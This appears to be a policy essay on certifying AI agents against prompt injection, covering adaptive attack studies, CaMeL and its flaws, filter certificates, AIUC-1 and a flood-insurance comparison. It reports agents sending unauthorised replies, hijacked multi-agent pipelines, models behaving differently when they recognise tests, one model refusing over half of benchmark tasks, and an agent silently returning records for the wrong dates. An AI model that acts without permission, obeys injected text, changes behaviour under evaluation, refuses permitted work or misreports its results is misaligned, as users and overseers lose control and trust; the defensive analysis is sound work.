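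A second experiment gives more reason for caution about relying on a clean test. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave an email assistant 4,300 injections that people had written for an earlier public challenge. The assistant ran on SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injection, and sent no unauthorised emails. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of unauthorised emails is 0.07%. They then gave the same model the emails with false claims of authority. Although the user had asked only for a summary or something similar, the model sent a reply 88.2% of the time, compared with 54.0% for the base model without the extra training.

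The false claims explain only a small part of this. SecAlign also replied to 85.1% of the neutral emails, so its main fault was a general tendency to act without permission. The two tests also gave the assistant different instructions, but a buyer who had seen only the 4,300 failed attacks would have had no warning of the fault.

### Adaptive attackers

An adaptive attacker looks for whatever a static test has missed and uses failed attempts to work out what to change. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks against 12 published defences. For most of the defences, the reported attack success rates were close to zero, but the adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

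Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian repeated the exercise with their email assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had again authorised no replies, and an attack succeeded if the assistant sent one. Their prepared emails, the static baseline, succeeded 0.67% of the time, or one in 150. If those were 150 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 3%. They then had a second copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the attacks. It could read the assistant's standing instructions and had three runs at each of 150 scenarios, with up to 15 attempts per run and feedback after each attempt. It succeeded in 96.7% of cases.

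The statistics for the static test were correct, but they describe only how the assistant responds to emails like the prepared ones, and the attacker wrote different emails.

The attacker's first email worked in 61.4% of cases, so persistence accounts for less of the result than one might expect. The most successful emails also worked unchanged on other companies' models, at rates from 63.3% on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to 92.6% on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. An attacker can therefore practise on one system and send the real target a single email. Limiting the number of attempts is easy to build into a product but would not stop this.

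The experiment has limits. Suppliers have since replaced the models it tested. It counted an unauthorised acknowledgement as a successful attack, which does far less harm than a leaked case file. The attacker also had the assistant's instructions, which an outsider would first have to obtain, though the Bing Chat case shows that this can happen. Adaptive attacks also do not always succeed. The 0.41% rate for Fable 5 on coding came from adaptive attacks too, with 200 attempts per scenario.

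A low success rate for attackers who adapt to the defense is much better evidence than a low rate on a fixed set of attacks, but its value depends on how good the attackers were. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, while a failed one shows only that a particular attacker, with a particular budget and knowledge, did not find one. A success rate is therefore of little use without its threat model, which states what an attacker is assumed to be able to do. A buyer should ask what the attackers knew about the product, how long they had, and whether they could learn from their failures.

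Static tests are still useful. They are cheap, they allow a fair comparison between products on the same attacks, and a supplier can repeat them overnight to see whether an update has reopened an old weakness. They are also a reasonable guide to how well a product will resist the many real attackers who will copy something that worked elsewhere.

### When a result expires

A test result applies to the system as tested, including the model, its standing instructions, its tools and any filters around it. Changing any of these can change the rate at which attacks succeed.

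A single sentence in an assistant's instructions can change the result of an attack test. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments, an assistant received an email thread that combined an authorised request with one that needed permission, such as a message to an outside company. GPT-5.4 carried out the unauthorised part in 34% of scenarios. When the instructions added that any message to an outsider needed the user's approval, the rate fell to zero, and the rate for the older GPT-5.2 fell from 65% to 12%. Anyone who later deleted that sentence while tidying the instructions would invalidate the test result, probably without realising it.

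The gap between Opus 4.6's rates for coding and for operating a screen suggests that tools matter at least as much. If the benefits office tested an agent that could only read email and then connected it to the payments system, the old rate would not measure the risk of fraudulent payments.

Models change quickly too. Anthropic published a card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, describing it as its most robust model to date on the external benchmark for indirect injection. Its card for Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for an update, on 7 October. If a product follows these releases, an annual test of it would be out of date for most of the year, because the tested model would no longer be in use. Even if the product kept the old model, the result would not hold indefinitely,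 because attackers keep learning.

A model may also behave differently in the test than in ordinary use from the first day. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, found that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier. They worry mainly that tests will miss dangerous capabilities. But if a model is also more careful about suspicious emails when it recognises a test, the published rate of successful attacks will be too low.

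### Risk certificates for filters

Some researchers have tried to turn test results into a formal guarantee. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) does this for filters that screen text before or after it reaches an AI system. The filter is an ordinary language model instructed to answer "block" or "allow". The certificate is a calculated limit on the share of attacks the filter misses, and it involves no outside assessor.

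The deployer first chooses a ceiling on the share of attacks the filter may miss, such as 10%. In the simpler of the two methods, a program writes 20 sets of instructions for the filter. It tests each set on labelled examples that were not used to write the instructions, and calculates an upper bound on the miss rate. The calculation generalizes the rule of three so that it also works when the filter has missed some attacks. The program discards every set whose bound is above the ceiling and, from the rest, keeps the one that lets through the most harmless text.

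With 20 candidates, one might pass by luck. To allow for this, the method requires 99.5% confidence in each candidate, which gives 90% confidence in the whole selection. If no candidate passes, there is no certificate, which happened in 4 of the 12 prompt-injection settings that Jawad and colleagues tried. Their second method rewrites the instructions in response to earlier results, with restricted access to the test data so that it can't simply fit the instructions to the examples. It produced a certificate in all 12 settings.

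The experiments set ceilings of 10%, 20% and 30% on the miss rate. In every case with a certificate, the miss rate on fresh examples stayed within the ceiling. A lower ceiling generally meant blocking more harmless text. With GPT-5.4 mini as the filter and a 10% ceiling, the second method missed 1% of the indirect injections and let through 78% of the harmless text. With a 30% ceiling, it missed 18% and let through 89%. At the benefits office, the filter with the 10% ceiling might send more than a fifth of the genuine email to a clerk.

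A ceiling of 10% is high for a security product, but a much lower one requires much more data. Under the first method, a candidate that misses nothing needs 51 sample attacks to qualify for a 10% ceiling and about 5,300 for a 0.1% ceiling.

The certificate also assumes that future attacks are drawn independently from the same distribution as the examples. Jawad and colleagues state that a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the filter's model can invalidate it, and that it does not cover adaptive attackers. They separately tested an attacker who could make up to 100 attempts with each example. The filter with the 10% ceiling never missed more than 7%, while a filter using instructions from one ordinary optimisation program missed 80% by the fortieth attempt. This is encouraging, but it is only a test result, and the certificate does not cover it.

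They recommend such filters as one layer of defence among several. The benefits office could use one so that fewer attacks reach its agent. To protect the former partner's address from a man willing to keep rewriting his email, the office would still need the rule that stops the agent from opening her file.

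## What can be certified, and the case for requiring it

A supplier could get certification for either a filter or the rule that keeps the benefits office's agent out of the former partner's file. Certification of the rule would be worth much more, because only the rule works whatever an email contains.

An assessor can certify a property of a product's design, the result of a test, or the way an organisation manages its work. A design certificate covers what an attacker cannot do under stated assumptions. A test certificate records how a product fared against one collection of attacks. A management certificate confirms that a company has people and procedures for finding and fixing problems, but the company may still sell an agent that a single malicious email can hijack.

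### The lethal trifecta

A certifier can check from a list of an agent's tools whether it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and the ability to communicate externally, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". The benefits office's agent has all three. Data theft by injection requires all of them, because the attacker's text has to reach the model, and the model has to be able to read the data and send it out. If a designer removes any one capability, the theft fails even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

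The office could remove the agent's access to private data by giving it only the published benefit rules. The agent could then tell residents which form to fill in, but not why a payment was late. An online form with only tick boxes would keep out untrusted text, but it would not help residents whose problems did not fit the boxes. Or the agent could write drafts that only a clerk can send. This would keep most of the agent's usefulness but lose much of the saving in staff time, and it would rely on the clerk to notice when a draft contains somebody else's address.

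An assessor has to find every way an agent could leak data, and Willison thinks there are almost limitless ways. An agent that can load an image or display a link can pass data to an attacker without sending an email. Users can also recreate the trifecta by connecting new tools. In Willison's example, one connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, supplied all three capabilities because it could read comments from strangers, open private projects and publish changes.

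Removing an agent's ability to contact outsiders prevents data theft but not sabotage. The agent could still follow an injected instruction to change the bank account on somebody's claim.

### How CaMeL works

Many useful agents need all three capabilities. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind researchers, lets an agent keep them but restricts what a stranger's text can make it do. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the design with the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

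A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there. The planning model never receives the email, so nothing in the email can add a step to the program.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. It fetches the email and gives it to a second model, the quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return an answer in a fixed format, here an email address. If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's password resets, the quarantined model cannot carry it out.

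The attacker might still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address. The DeepMind researchers pointed out this weakness in the two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. To guard against it, CaMeL's interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people allowed to read it. Any value derived from others inherits their labels. Before each tool runs, the interpreter checks the labels against rules written in advance. Bob's address came from an untrusted email, so the interpreter sends the reminder only if the user already trusts the address. Otherwise it asks the user.

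This check is a good subject for a certificate because it doesn't involve a model. Security engineers normally build guarantees on components that behave predictably. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) note that a language model might refuse forbidden actions 99% of the time, and attackers could exploit the other 1%. They think it may be impossible to build a provable defence on such a component.

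### How many tasks CaMeL loses

AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for these designs, has 97 ordinary tasks set in an office, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel service. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided each setting's tools among several cooperating agents and ran the tasks with and without CaMeL. They left out CaMeL's data rules, so their results measure only the effect of fixing the plan in advance. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with the data rules off and then on.

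| Tester | Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL, data rules off | With CaMeL, data rules on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | not tested |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | not tested |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | not tested |
| Garby and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | not tested | 66.7% | 37.5% |

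Fable 5 refused more than half of the tasks, perhaps because it detected that the benchmark was built around attacks, so its row covers only the 45 tasks it attempted.

The newer models lost much less than GPT-4.1, probably because they are better at writing a complete program in advance. The data rules caused a large loss even with a fairly strong model. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival design, reports a similar trade-off. None of 629 attacks succeeded against its adapted version of CaMeL, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own design completed 59, but a few attacks succeeded.

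Most of the lost tasks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiments failed because the agent had to settle its plan before reading anything. An ordinary agent can fetch a second file if the first shows that it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the planning model foresaw the need. In some failures, one agent could not find records for the requested dates and returned records for nearby dates instead, and the rest of the program continued as if the dates had not changed.

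The benefit was large for the weaker models. Averaged over five models, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. But GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so its benchmark results show no security gain to justify the loss of 13 percentage points. The case for using CaMeL with a strong model rests on attacks outside the benchmark, since an injected instruction cannot add a step to a finished plan, however it is worded.

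### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL protects the agent's plan from injected text, but the user's request can require the agent to act on text that an attacker can change. In one of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a text file and pay whoever it names. If an attacker replaces the file's contents with a false bill, the agent does what the user asked and pays it. Garby and colleagues found that their agent, Randori, failed in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs, both in this way. Three other research groups were left with similar failures. As with Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund emails, the agent needs evidence beyond the text it is given.

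Untrusted text can also affect which planned steps the agent takes. If the program contains one action for approved claims and another for refused ones, a forged approval may trigger the wrong action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where this weakness is worse. An advertisement made to look like a cookie notice could get the agent to click on it.

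CaMeL's software also had mistakes. Garby and colleagues describe a program that changes a variable unless a customer's bank balance is high. CaMeL's interpreter updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable, so the unchanged variable still counts as public, although anyone who sees its value learns that the balance is high. An attacker would first have to get such code into a plan, which CaMeL makes difficult. But an assessor who had certified that private data could never reach an unauthorised reader would have been wrong.

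Combining several protected agents creates another gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in an applicant database to email the data to an outsider. They then asked a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, to send Julie a summary of some job applications on Slack. The agent that read the database and the coordinating agent both followed their plans. The coordinator then pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated everything from the coordinator as a trusted request, so it wrote a plan that sent the summary to both Julie and the outsider.

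A buyer who combines certified agents therefore cannot assume that the whole system has the certified property. Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this problem with multi-CaMeL, in which agents pass instructions and untrusted data to each other separately. No attack in their tests succeeded against it, but GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, from 73.2% to 66.0%.

### CaMeL at the benefits office

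CaMeL needs a trusted request, but the benefits office gets its requests from strangers, so the only trusted request is the office's standing instruction to answer the morning's email. The planning model has to write a program for this without knowing what any resident wants. The program therefore needs a branch for each kind of email the office expects, such as a question about a payment date or a missing document, and one that sends everything else to a clerk. A quarantined model reads each email and picks the branch.

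The labels would give the former partner a second layer of protection. Her case file would carry a label naming her as the only resident allowed to read it. If a fault caused the program to open her file while answering the man's email, any reply drafted from the file would inherit the label, and the interpreter would not send it to him.

The agent could still answer questions about payment dates and missing documents. It would lose the tasks in which a stranger's text legitimately decides what happens next:

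- A resident attaches a letter from her landlord, who wants the office to confirm her award to a letting agent. The letting agent's address comes from untrusted text, so a clerk has to approve it.
- A resident writes that a decision on her sister's claim has affected her own. The agent would need her sister's file, which the labels forbid it to share with her.
- A resident forwards a court order and asks the office to comply with it. The planning model could not have foreseen what the order would require.

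Unusual cases like these are often the urgent ones, so an average completion rate may understate the loss to residents. They also produce approval requests, and Willison worries that people who see too many requests start approving everything.

Some harm would still be possible. For example, someone could inject text that makes the quarantined model overstate their entitlement, then show the office's reply to a landlord or lender.

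CaMeL also checks one action at a time, so it has no natural way to express a rule such as "every email must end in a reply or reach a clerk". *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check for such rules. Its software turns the program into a map of everything it could do and checks every route through the map before the agent uses any tool. If a route breaks a rule, the software sends that route to the planning model, which tries again. The map simplifies loops, so the check sometimes rejects a safe program. The main benefit for the office is that the check would catch a program that could overlook an email, and would do so before the morning's work began.

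### The Common Criteria

Governments have certified security products against stated threat models since the 1990s under an international standard called the Common Criteria. The supplier writes a document called the security target, which identifies the exact version of the product, the threats it should resist, the functions meant to resist them, and the conditions the product assumes. An approved laboratory evaluates the product against this document, and a national authority issues the certificate. Each certificate traditionally has an assurance level from 1 to 7, which reflects how thorough the evaluation was, not how many threats the product resists.

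In 2002 Microsoft obtained a level 4 certificate for Windows 2000. The evaluation used a standard set of requirements written for well-managed organisations whose users were not hostile. The following summer, the Blaster worm spread across the internet through computers running Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The certificate was accurate, but it did not cover the threats customers faced when they connected their computers to the internet.

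A security target for the benefits office's agent could be short. The threat would be anyone who can send the office any number of emails with any content. The supplier would assume that the office's register of email addresses is correct. The certificate would cover the software that opens only the sender's file and replies only to the registered address. The laboratory could inspect this software without testing the language model, and the certificate would remain valid if the model changed.

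General-purpose assistants are much harder to certify in this way. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an ordinary app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's needs change with every request. If a user asks it to comment on a programming issue, it should be able to write only in one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, it should lose that permission. Somebody or something has to work out the new permissions each time, possibly after the agent has read a stranger's text, so a laboratory cannot inspect them in advance.

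### ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, requires organisations that develop or use AI to assign responsibilities, assess risks, monitor their systems and correct problems. Certification bodies, which answer to separate accreditation bodies, audit the organisation against these requirements. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, stresses that the standard covers the management of AI and not the behaviour of any one agent. A certified supplier should have someone responsible for responding when an injection succeeds, but its certificate is no evidence of how often injections will succeed.

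AIUC-1, which the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, is closer to what the office needs. Its more than 50 requirements for AI agents cover safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. They include technical safeguards, attack tests and company procedures, so the standard combines all three objects of certification. AIUC runs the attack tests and issues the certificate, while an audit firm examines the other evidence. Schellman was the first accredited auditor. Another firm, Sensiba, has provisional accreditation and describes the work as a review of code, settings and logs, followed by thousands of hostile prompts.

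AIUC repeats the tests every quarter between annual audits and revises the standard just as often, which is sensible given how quickly models and attacks change. But Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask for the latest quarterly results. Buyers also have to check what the certificate covers, because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent" and the supplier decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. A certificate for an agent that answers questions from a help page would be little use to an office that wants the same company's agent to read case files.

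Some of the safety and society requirements involve judgement, and Zeltser warns that a supplier may be able to meet them with documents alone. The office should therefore ask how AIUC tested each safeguard it depends on.

### AIUC's several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and offers insurance that depends on them. Zeltser reports that the security commentator Zack Korman has criticized this arrangement for creating a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares it to that of the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A strict certifier would lose both certification fees and insurance customers. The supplier also chooses its auditor, so audit firms that want repeat business have a reason to make their audits quick and easy.

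AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money when a certified agent failed. Rune Kvist, one of the founders, told Fortune (2025) that insurance creates a financial incentive to reduce risk and lets insurers require particular precautions. In Orrick's *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), he describes the certificate and the insurance as two ways to build confidence between agent companies and their customers. Schellman says it acts only as an independent assessor and does not sell advice to its clients.

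The founders' argument is a good one for a company that pays claims out of its own money. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* cites press reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer and earns a commission on the policies. If so, other companies bear most of the losses, while AIUC earns more by selling more. AIUC would still suffer if its customers kept making claims, because insurers would stop working with it, but this might take years. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it is not a disinterested critic.

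None of this means the tests are bad, but a government that made AIUC-1 compulsory would give one private company a great deal of power over who can sell an agent. The government could reasonably ask first for a separate body to accredit the auditors, as happens with ISO/IEC 42001, and for published figures on how often certified agents fail.

### The case for compulsory certification

The benefits office cannot tell a safe agent from an unsafe one by watching a demonstration, because both answer the sample emails well. The safer agent may look worse, because it sends more emails to a clerk. A supplier that adopts something like CaMeL may therefore lose the contract to a less careful competitor, since buyers notice the tasks its agent gives up but cannot see the added security. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a similar problem in the used-car market, where sellers of good cars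 struggle to get a fair price because buyers cannot judge quality. A voluntary certificate helps only with buyers who understand it and will pay for it. If every supplier has to meet the same requirement, none loses business to a competitor that ignores it.

Even a well-informed buyer might choose badly on behalf of other people. The office gets the savings from the agent, while the former partner bears much of the risk. Governments do not usually let a restaurant decide how much risk of food poisoning its customers should face, even though those customers, unlike the former partner, can go elsewhere.

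Compensation also cannot undo some harms. It might help the former partner move house, but it is no use if the man has already attacked her. The law has to address harms like this before the agent goes into use.

A strict requirement can also change what suppliers build. If buyers accept a low attack success rate, suppliers will keep adjusting their filters. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. If the law instead required that no email could cause an agent to send one resident's file to another resident, better filters would not be enough, and suppliers would have to put the control in ordinary software outside the model, where an assessor can inspect it.

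Advocates of provably safe AI hold the strongest version of this view. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that powerful AI systems should run only with mathematical proof that they meet stated safety requirements. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents translate each important action into logic, so that separate software can block any action that breaks a fixed rule, even if the model is hostile. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes that governments license private regulators and require AI developers to pay one of them for oversight. Compulsory certification also has precedents in security, such as CMMC, the US Department of Defense's programme for its contractors.

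These arguments support requiring specific, limited guarantees. A law requiring immunity from every injection would effectively ban agents that have to act on claims they cannot check.

### Objections to compulsory certification

A certificate can make a buyer less careful. Officials who see that an agent is certified may skip the threat model, as some Windows 2000 customers presumably did, and may connect the agent to systems the assessor never considered. Requiring certification by law makes this more likely, because people tend to assume that a product they are allowed to buy is safe. Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring a one-page statement of what the certificate leaves out, but busy officials may not read it.

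Certificates that depend on tests also go out of date when suppliers change their models, which some now do every few weeks. Requiring a new certificate for each change would delay urgent repairs, and Microsoft took five months to fix EchoLeak even though it needed no outside approval. Without that requirement, the certificate may no longer match the product. This objection is much weaker for designs that keep their controls outside the model, which gives regulators a good reason to prefer certificates for such designs.

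Certification takes money and time. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* estimates that AIUC-1 takes 5 to 10 weeks for a company that already has procedures for managing AI. A large supplier can easily manage this, but a small one may leave the market, and the office may then have fewer products to choose from. The expense and delay seem reasonable for an agent that reads benefit files and excessive for one that suggests names for meeting rooms, so a compulsory scheme would need to base its requirements on what the agent can do.

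The most serious drawback is lost usefulness. In Garby and colleagues' tests, CaMeL's data rules cut the share of completed banking tasks by almost half. If the law required such rules everywhere, many people would get slower service to protect against attacks that might never have come. A resident who waits six weeks for a decision about her rent could be evicted, and money cannot fully put that right either. The argument about irreparable harm therefore applies both for and against a requirement, and a regulator has to compare the likely number and severity of the harms on each side.

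It also matters who picks the assessor. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to schemes in which AI developers choose among competing private certifiers, since developers will favour the lenient ones. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because insurers would risk their own capital when they assess a developer. That would improve the assessor's incentives, but insurance alone lets a developer keep causing a harm as long as it can afford the premium.

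A regulator should also specify the protection a system must provide, for example that no resident's file reaches another resident, and leave suppliers free to change the design. CaMeL looked like the best available protection in 2025, but within a year or so researchers had found leaks in its software and a way around it in systems with several agents. A law that named CaMeL would have required suppliers to use it despite those weaknesses.

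### Cheaper proofs

Mathematical proof used to be too expensive for most commercial software. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, met its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. AI systems can now write long proofs in languages such as Lean. A small program checks every step, so a buyer does not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. A certificate backed by proof therefore no longer needs a team of specialists working for years.

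Garby and colleagues wrote a programming language for AI agents, called LLMbda, along with the software that runs it and calls the language model. Lean has checked their proof that, in every LLMbda program, untrusted text cannot influence any action reserved for trusted data unless the plan explicitly marks the text as trusted. The one exception is that untrusted text can still influence such an action by affecting whether the program finishes. For plans that never mark text as trusted, the tool rules hold even if an attacker controls the model completely, so a supplier could replace the model without needing a new proof. The theorem also rules out the kind of labelling mistake that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL.

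Randori's protection reduced usefulness less than CaMeL's did. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the ordinary banking tasks, compared with 37.5% for CaMeL with its data rules on. Much of this difference comes from letting a plan mark an untrusted value as trusted where the task requires it, such as paying a bill described in a file. When Garby and colleagues removed that option, completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another. The option also made possible the two attacks that succeeded. The proof was still correct in both cases, because the plan had marked the file's contents as trusted.

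Cheaper proofs therefore weaken the objections about cost and stale certificates, at least for agents with a limited set of tools. They do less to answer the objection about lost usefulness, since a perfectly enforced rule still turns away the resident with the court order. The proof also depends on people labelling the data correctly and choosing the right rules. If a couple with a joint claim separate, somebody at the benefits office has to decide which of them may read the file, and the software will enforce that decision even if it is wrong.

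## How flood insurance works and where the comparison fails

Even a well-designed, certified agent will sometimes cause a loss, and somebody will have to pay for it. Owners of houses on floodplains have a similar problem. Nobody can guarantee that these houses will stay dry, yet millions of people live in them, and the US government has sold flood insurance since 1968.

Lawyers and policy groups have suggested flood insurance as a model for cyber risk in general. *The Case for a Federal Cyber Insurance Program*, a law article, considers it as a way to handle failures that hit many policyholders at once. BENS, a group of business executives concerned with national security, suggests in *Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop* (2024) that the government consider a single pool for all types of catastrophe, including floods and cyber attacks. The nearest proposal for prompt injection seems to be *Prompt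 Injection Has No Patch*, by Kovrr, a company that sells estimates of cyber risk. It advises firms to treat injection as a permanent condition, make someone responsible for it and estimate the likely loss. Nobody seems to have worked through the flood comparison for prompt injection in detail.

### Why the government sells flood insurance

In the early twentieth century, private insurers sold some flood cover. But a flood hits a whole valley at once, so the claims arrived together, and by mid-century most standard home policies no longer covered floods. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Surface Tension*, Congress then increasingly paid for disaster relief after big floods, which helped towns recover but gave householders less reason to insure themselves.

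The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP). The programme is meant to take over some of property owners' financial risk and to reduce flood damage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2025). It links the two purposes by selling insurance only in communities that agree to control building on land likely to flood. No law makes a community join, but residents of one that stays out can't buy the federal insurance and may struggle to get federal disaster aid. More than 22,000 communities have joined.

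### Maps and building rules

FEMA's maps mark "special flood hazard areas", where the chance of a flood is at least 1% in any year. A flood of this size is often called a 100-year flood, which makes it sound more remote than it is. If each year is independent, the chance of at least one such flood during a 30-year mortgage is:

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

This is the formula for repeated attacks, with years in place of attempts. A house just outside the line, with a 0.9% chance each year, still has a 24% chance over the same period. The government needed the line because a building rule has to either apply to a house or not, but the line doesn't separate safe houses from unsafe ones.

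The town adopts the map and minimum building rules into local law. Anyone who builds in the mapped zone needs a permit. The lowest floor of a new home must be at or above the base flood elevation, the height water would reach in the 1% flood. The town must also restrict building in the channel that carries floodwater, and require materials and methods that limit damage.

FEMA estimates that these rules prevent almost $2.4 billion of flood losses a year, even though enforcement is patchy. Two reviews commissioned by FEMA estimated that between 58% and 70% of buildings fully comply. If a town doesn't enforce the rules, FEMA can put it on probation and eventually suspend it from the flood insurance program.

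Flood maps are slow to change. A new one should take three to five years to produce, but often takes six and a half or more, and some rural maps date from the 1980s.

### Compulsory purchase and premiums

A homeowner in a mapped flood zone must buy flood insurance to get a mortgage that is federally backed or comes from a federally regulated bank. Someone who owns the house outright doesn't have to buy it. A private policy qualifies if its coverage is at least as broad as the federal policy's. The federal policy on a family home pays up to $250,000 for the building and $100,000 for its contents, but it doesn't cover a hotel stay during repairs.

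Not everyone who is required to buy flood insurance does. In New York City, 61% of the properties that had to have it were insured in 2012, when Hurricane Sandy struck, and 73% were by 2016.

FEMA used to base flood insurance premiums on a few broad characteristics, mainly the flood zone and the building's height relative to the expected flood, so neighbours with quite different risks could pay the same amount. Its new method, Risk Rating 2.0, estimates the risk to each property separately and includes flooding from heavy rain, which the old method left out. The zones still determine who must build higher and who must buy insurance, but they no longer affect premiums.

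Owners can lower their premiums by taking precautions, such as installing flood vents or raising machinery above the likely water level. Communities can also earn discounts of 5% to 45% for all their policyholders by doing more than the flood insurance programme requires (Horn 2026, *Mitigation and Multiple Loss Properties*). Only 6.6% of the communities in the programme take part in this discount scheme, but they hold more than 72% of the programme's policies.

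A discount is a useful incentive only if it rewards something that reduces losses, and some of the town discounts don't. *Flood Insurance* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that FEMA count only the activities that lower flood risk. The future of the town discounts is also in doubt, because according to Horn, local governments and the press reported in March 2026 that the contract to run them had been cancelled, and FEMA had published nothing about their status.

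### Elevation certificates

The programme also uses certificates. A surveyor, engineer or architect measures the height of a building's floors and machinery, and signs a form stating that the figures represent their "best efforts to interpret the data available". FEMA's *Elevation Certificate and Instructions* (2022) states that the form "is used only to certify building elevations". The town can use it to check that a new house meets the building rules. The owner can submit it to seek a lower premium, though nobody needs one to buy insurance, according to FEMA's answers to common questions, *Elevation Certificate* (2023). The form does not remove the owner's duty to insure.

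The programme has a separate certificate for floodproofing, which it mostly allows only for buildings that are not homes. The certificate covers a building designed to be watertight below the base flood elevation and gives no assurance above that height.

The surveyor certifies the height of a house's floor, and nobody in the programme certifies that the house cannot flood. A floor one foot above the base flood elevation will still get wet if a flood rises two feet above that elevation. The lender requires insurance because of such floods. A buyer of AI agents could combine certificates and insurance in the same way. The benefits office could ask for a certificate that its agent opens only the sender's file, and insure against losses that this rule doesn't prevent, such as when a reply misstates a resident's entitlement and causes her to lose a tenancy.

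An elevation certificate does not expire unless someone alters the building. A certificate for software outside the language model could last almost as long. But a certificate can stay accurate while the risk grows. If new building upstream raises the likely flood level, the house is more likely to flood even though its floor is still at the certified height. Similarly, if the office connected its agent to the payments system, the certificate for the file rule would still be true, but the office would have a new way to lose money.

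### Debt, discounts and uninsured homes

Until 2005 the programme covered most of its costs. Its debt to the Treasury never rose above about $920 million between 1980 and 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program Borrowing Authority* (2026). After Hurricane Katrina and two other severe hurricanes, the programme borrowed $16.6 billion in a single financial year. In 2017 Congress cancelled $16 billion of debt so that the programme could pay claims from three more hurricanes. The programme borrowed another $2 billion in February 2025 and now owes $22.525 billion.

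Policyholders pay the interest on the programme's debt, about $619 million a year, through their premiums, so people who insure a house today are paying for other people's past floods. GAO calculated in 2023 that repaying the debt over 30 years would require a first-year surcharge of about 60% on each policy, and thought full repayment unlikely. A private insurer with the same accounts would probably have collapsed. FEMA stated in 2025 that the programme was not designed to pay for several catastrophes in one year without extra financial help.

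Much of the debt comes from premiums that Congress keeps below cost. In December 2022 the median premium was $689 a year, but matching the risk would have required $1,288. Two-thirds of policies had a discount. Congress limits annual increases to 18% for most policyholders, so GAO expects it to take until 2037 for 95% of policies to reach the full price, with about $27 billion in premiums lost by then. The limit protects people who could not afford a sudden increase, but it also subsidises people who could. GAO would prefer to help those in need directly and charge everyone else the full price.

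Low premiums are a particular problem for houses that flood repeatedly. The programme cannot refuse to insure a house on the grounds that it is risky. Cackley (2026), in *Flood Risk Mitigation*, told Congress that properties with repeated losses make up about 2.5% of policies. By the end of 2021, properties with two or more losses had received 48% of all claim payments. The government can buy such a house and demolish it, but this usually takes at least two or three years, and the owner has to agree. From 1989 to 2025, FEMA raised, moved, floodproofed or bought out 12,972 properties with repeated losses. About 227,000 have had none of these measures, up from 131,000 in 2009.

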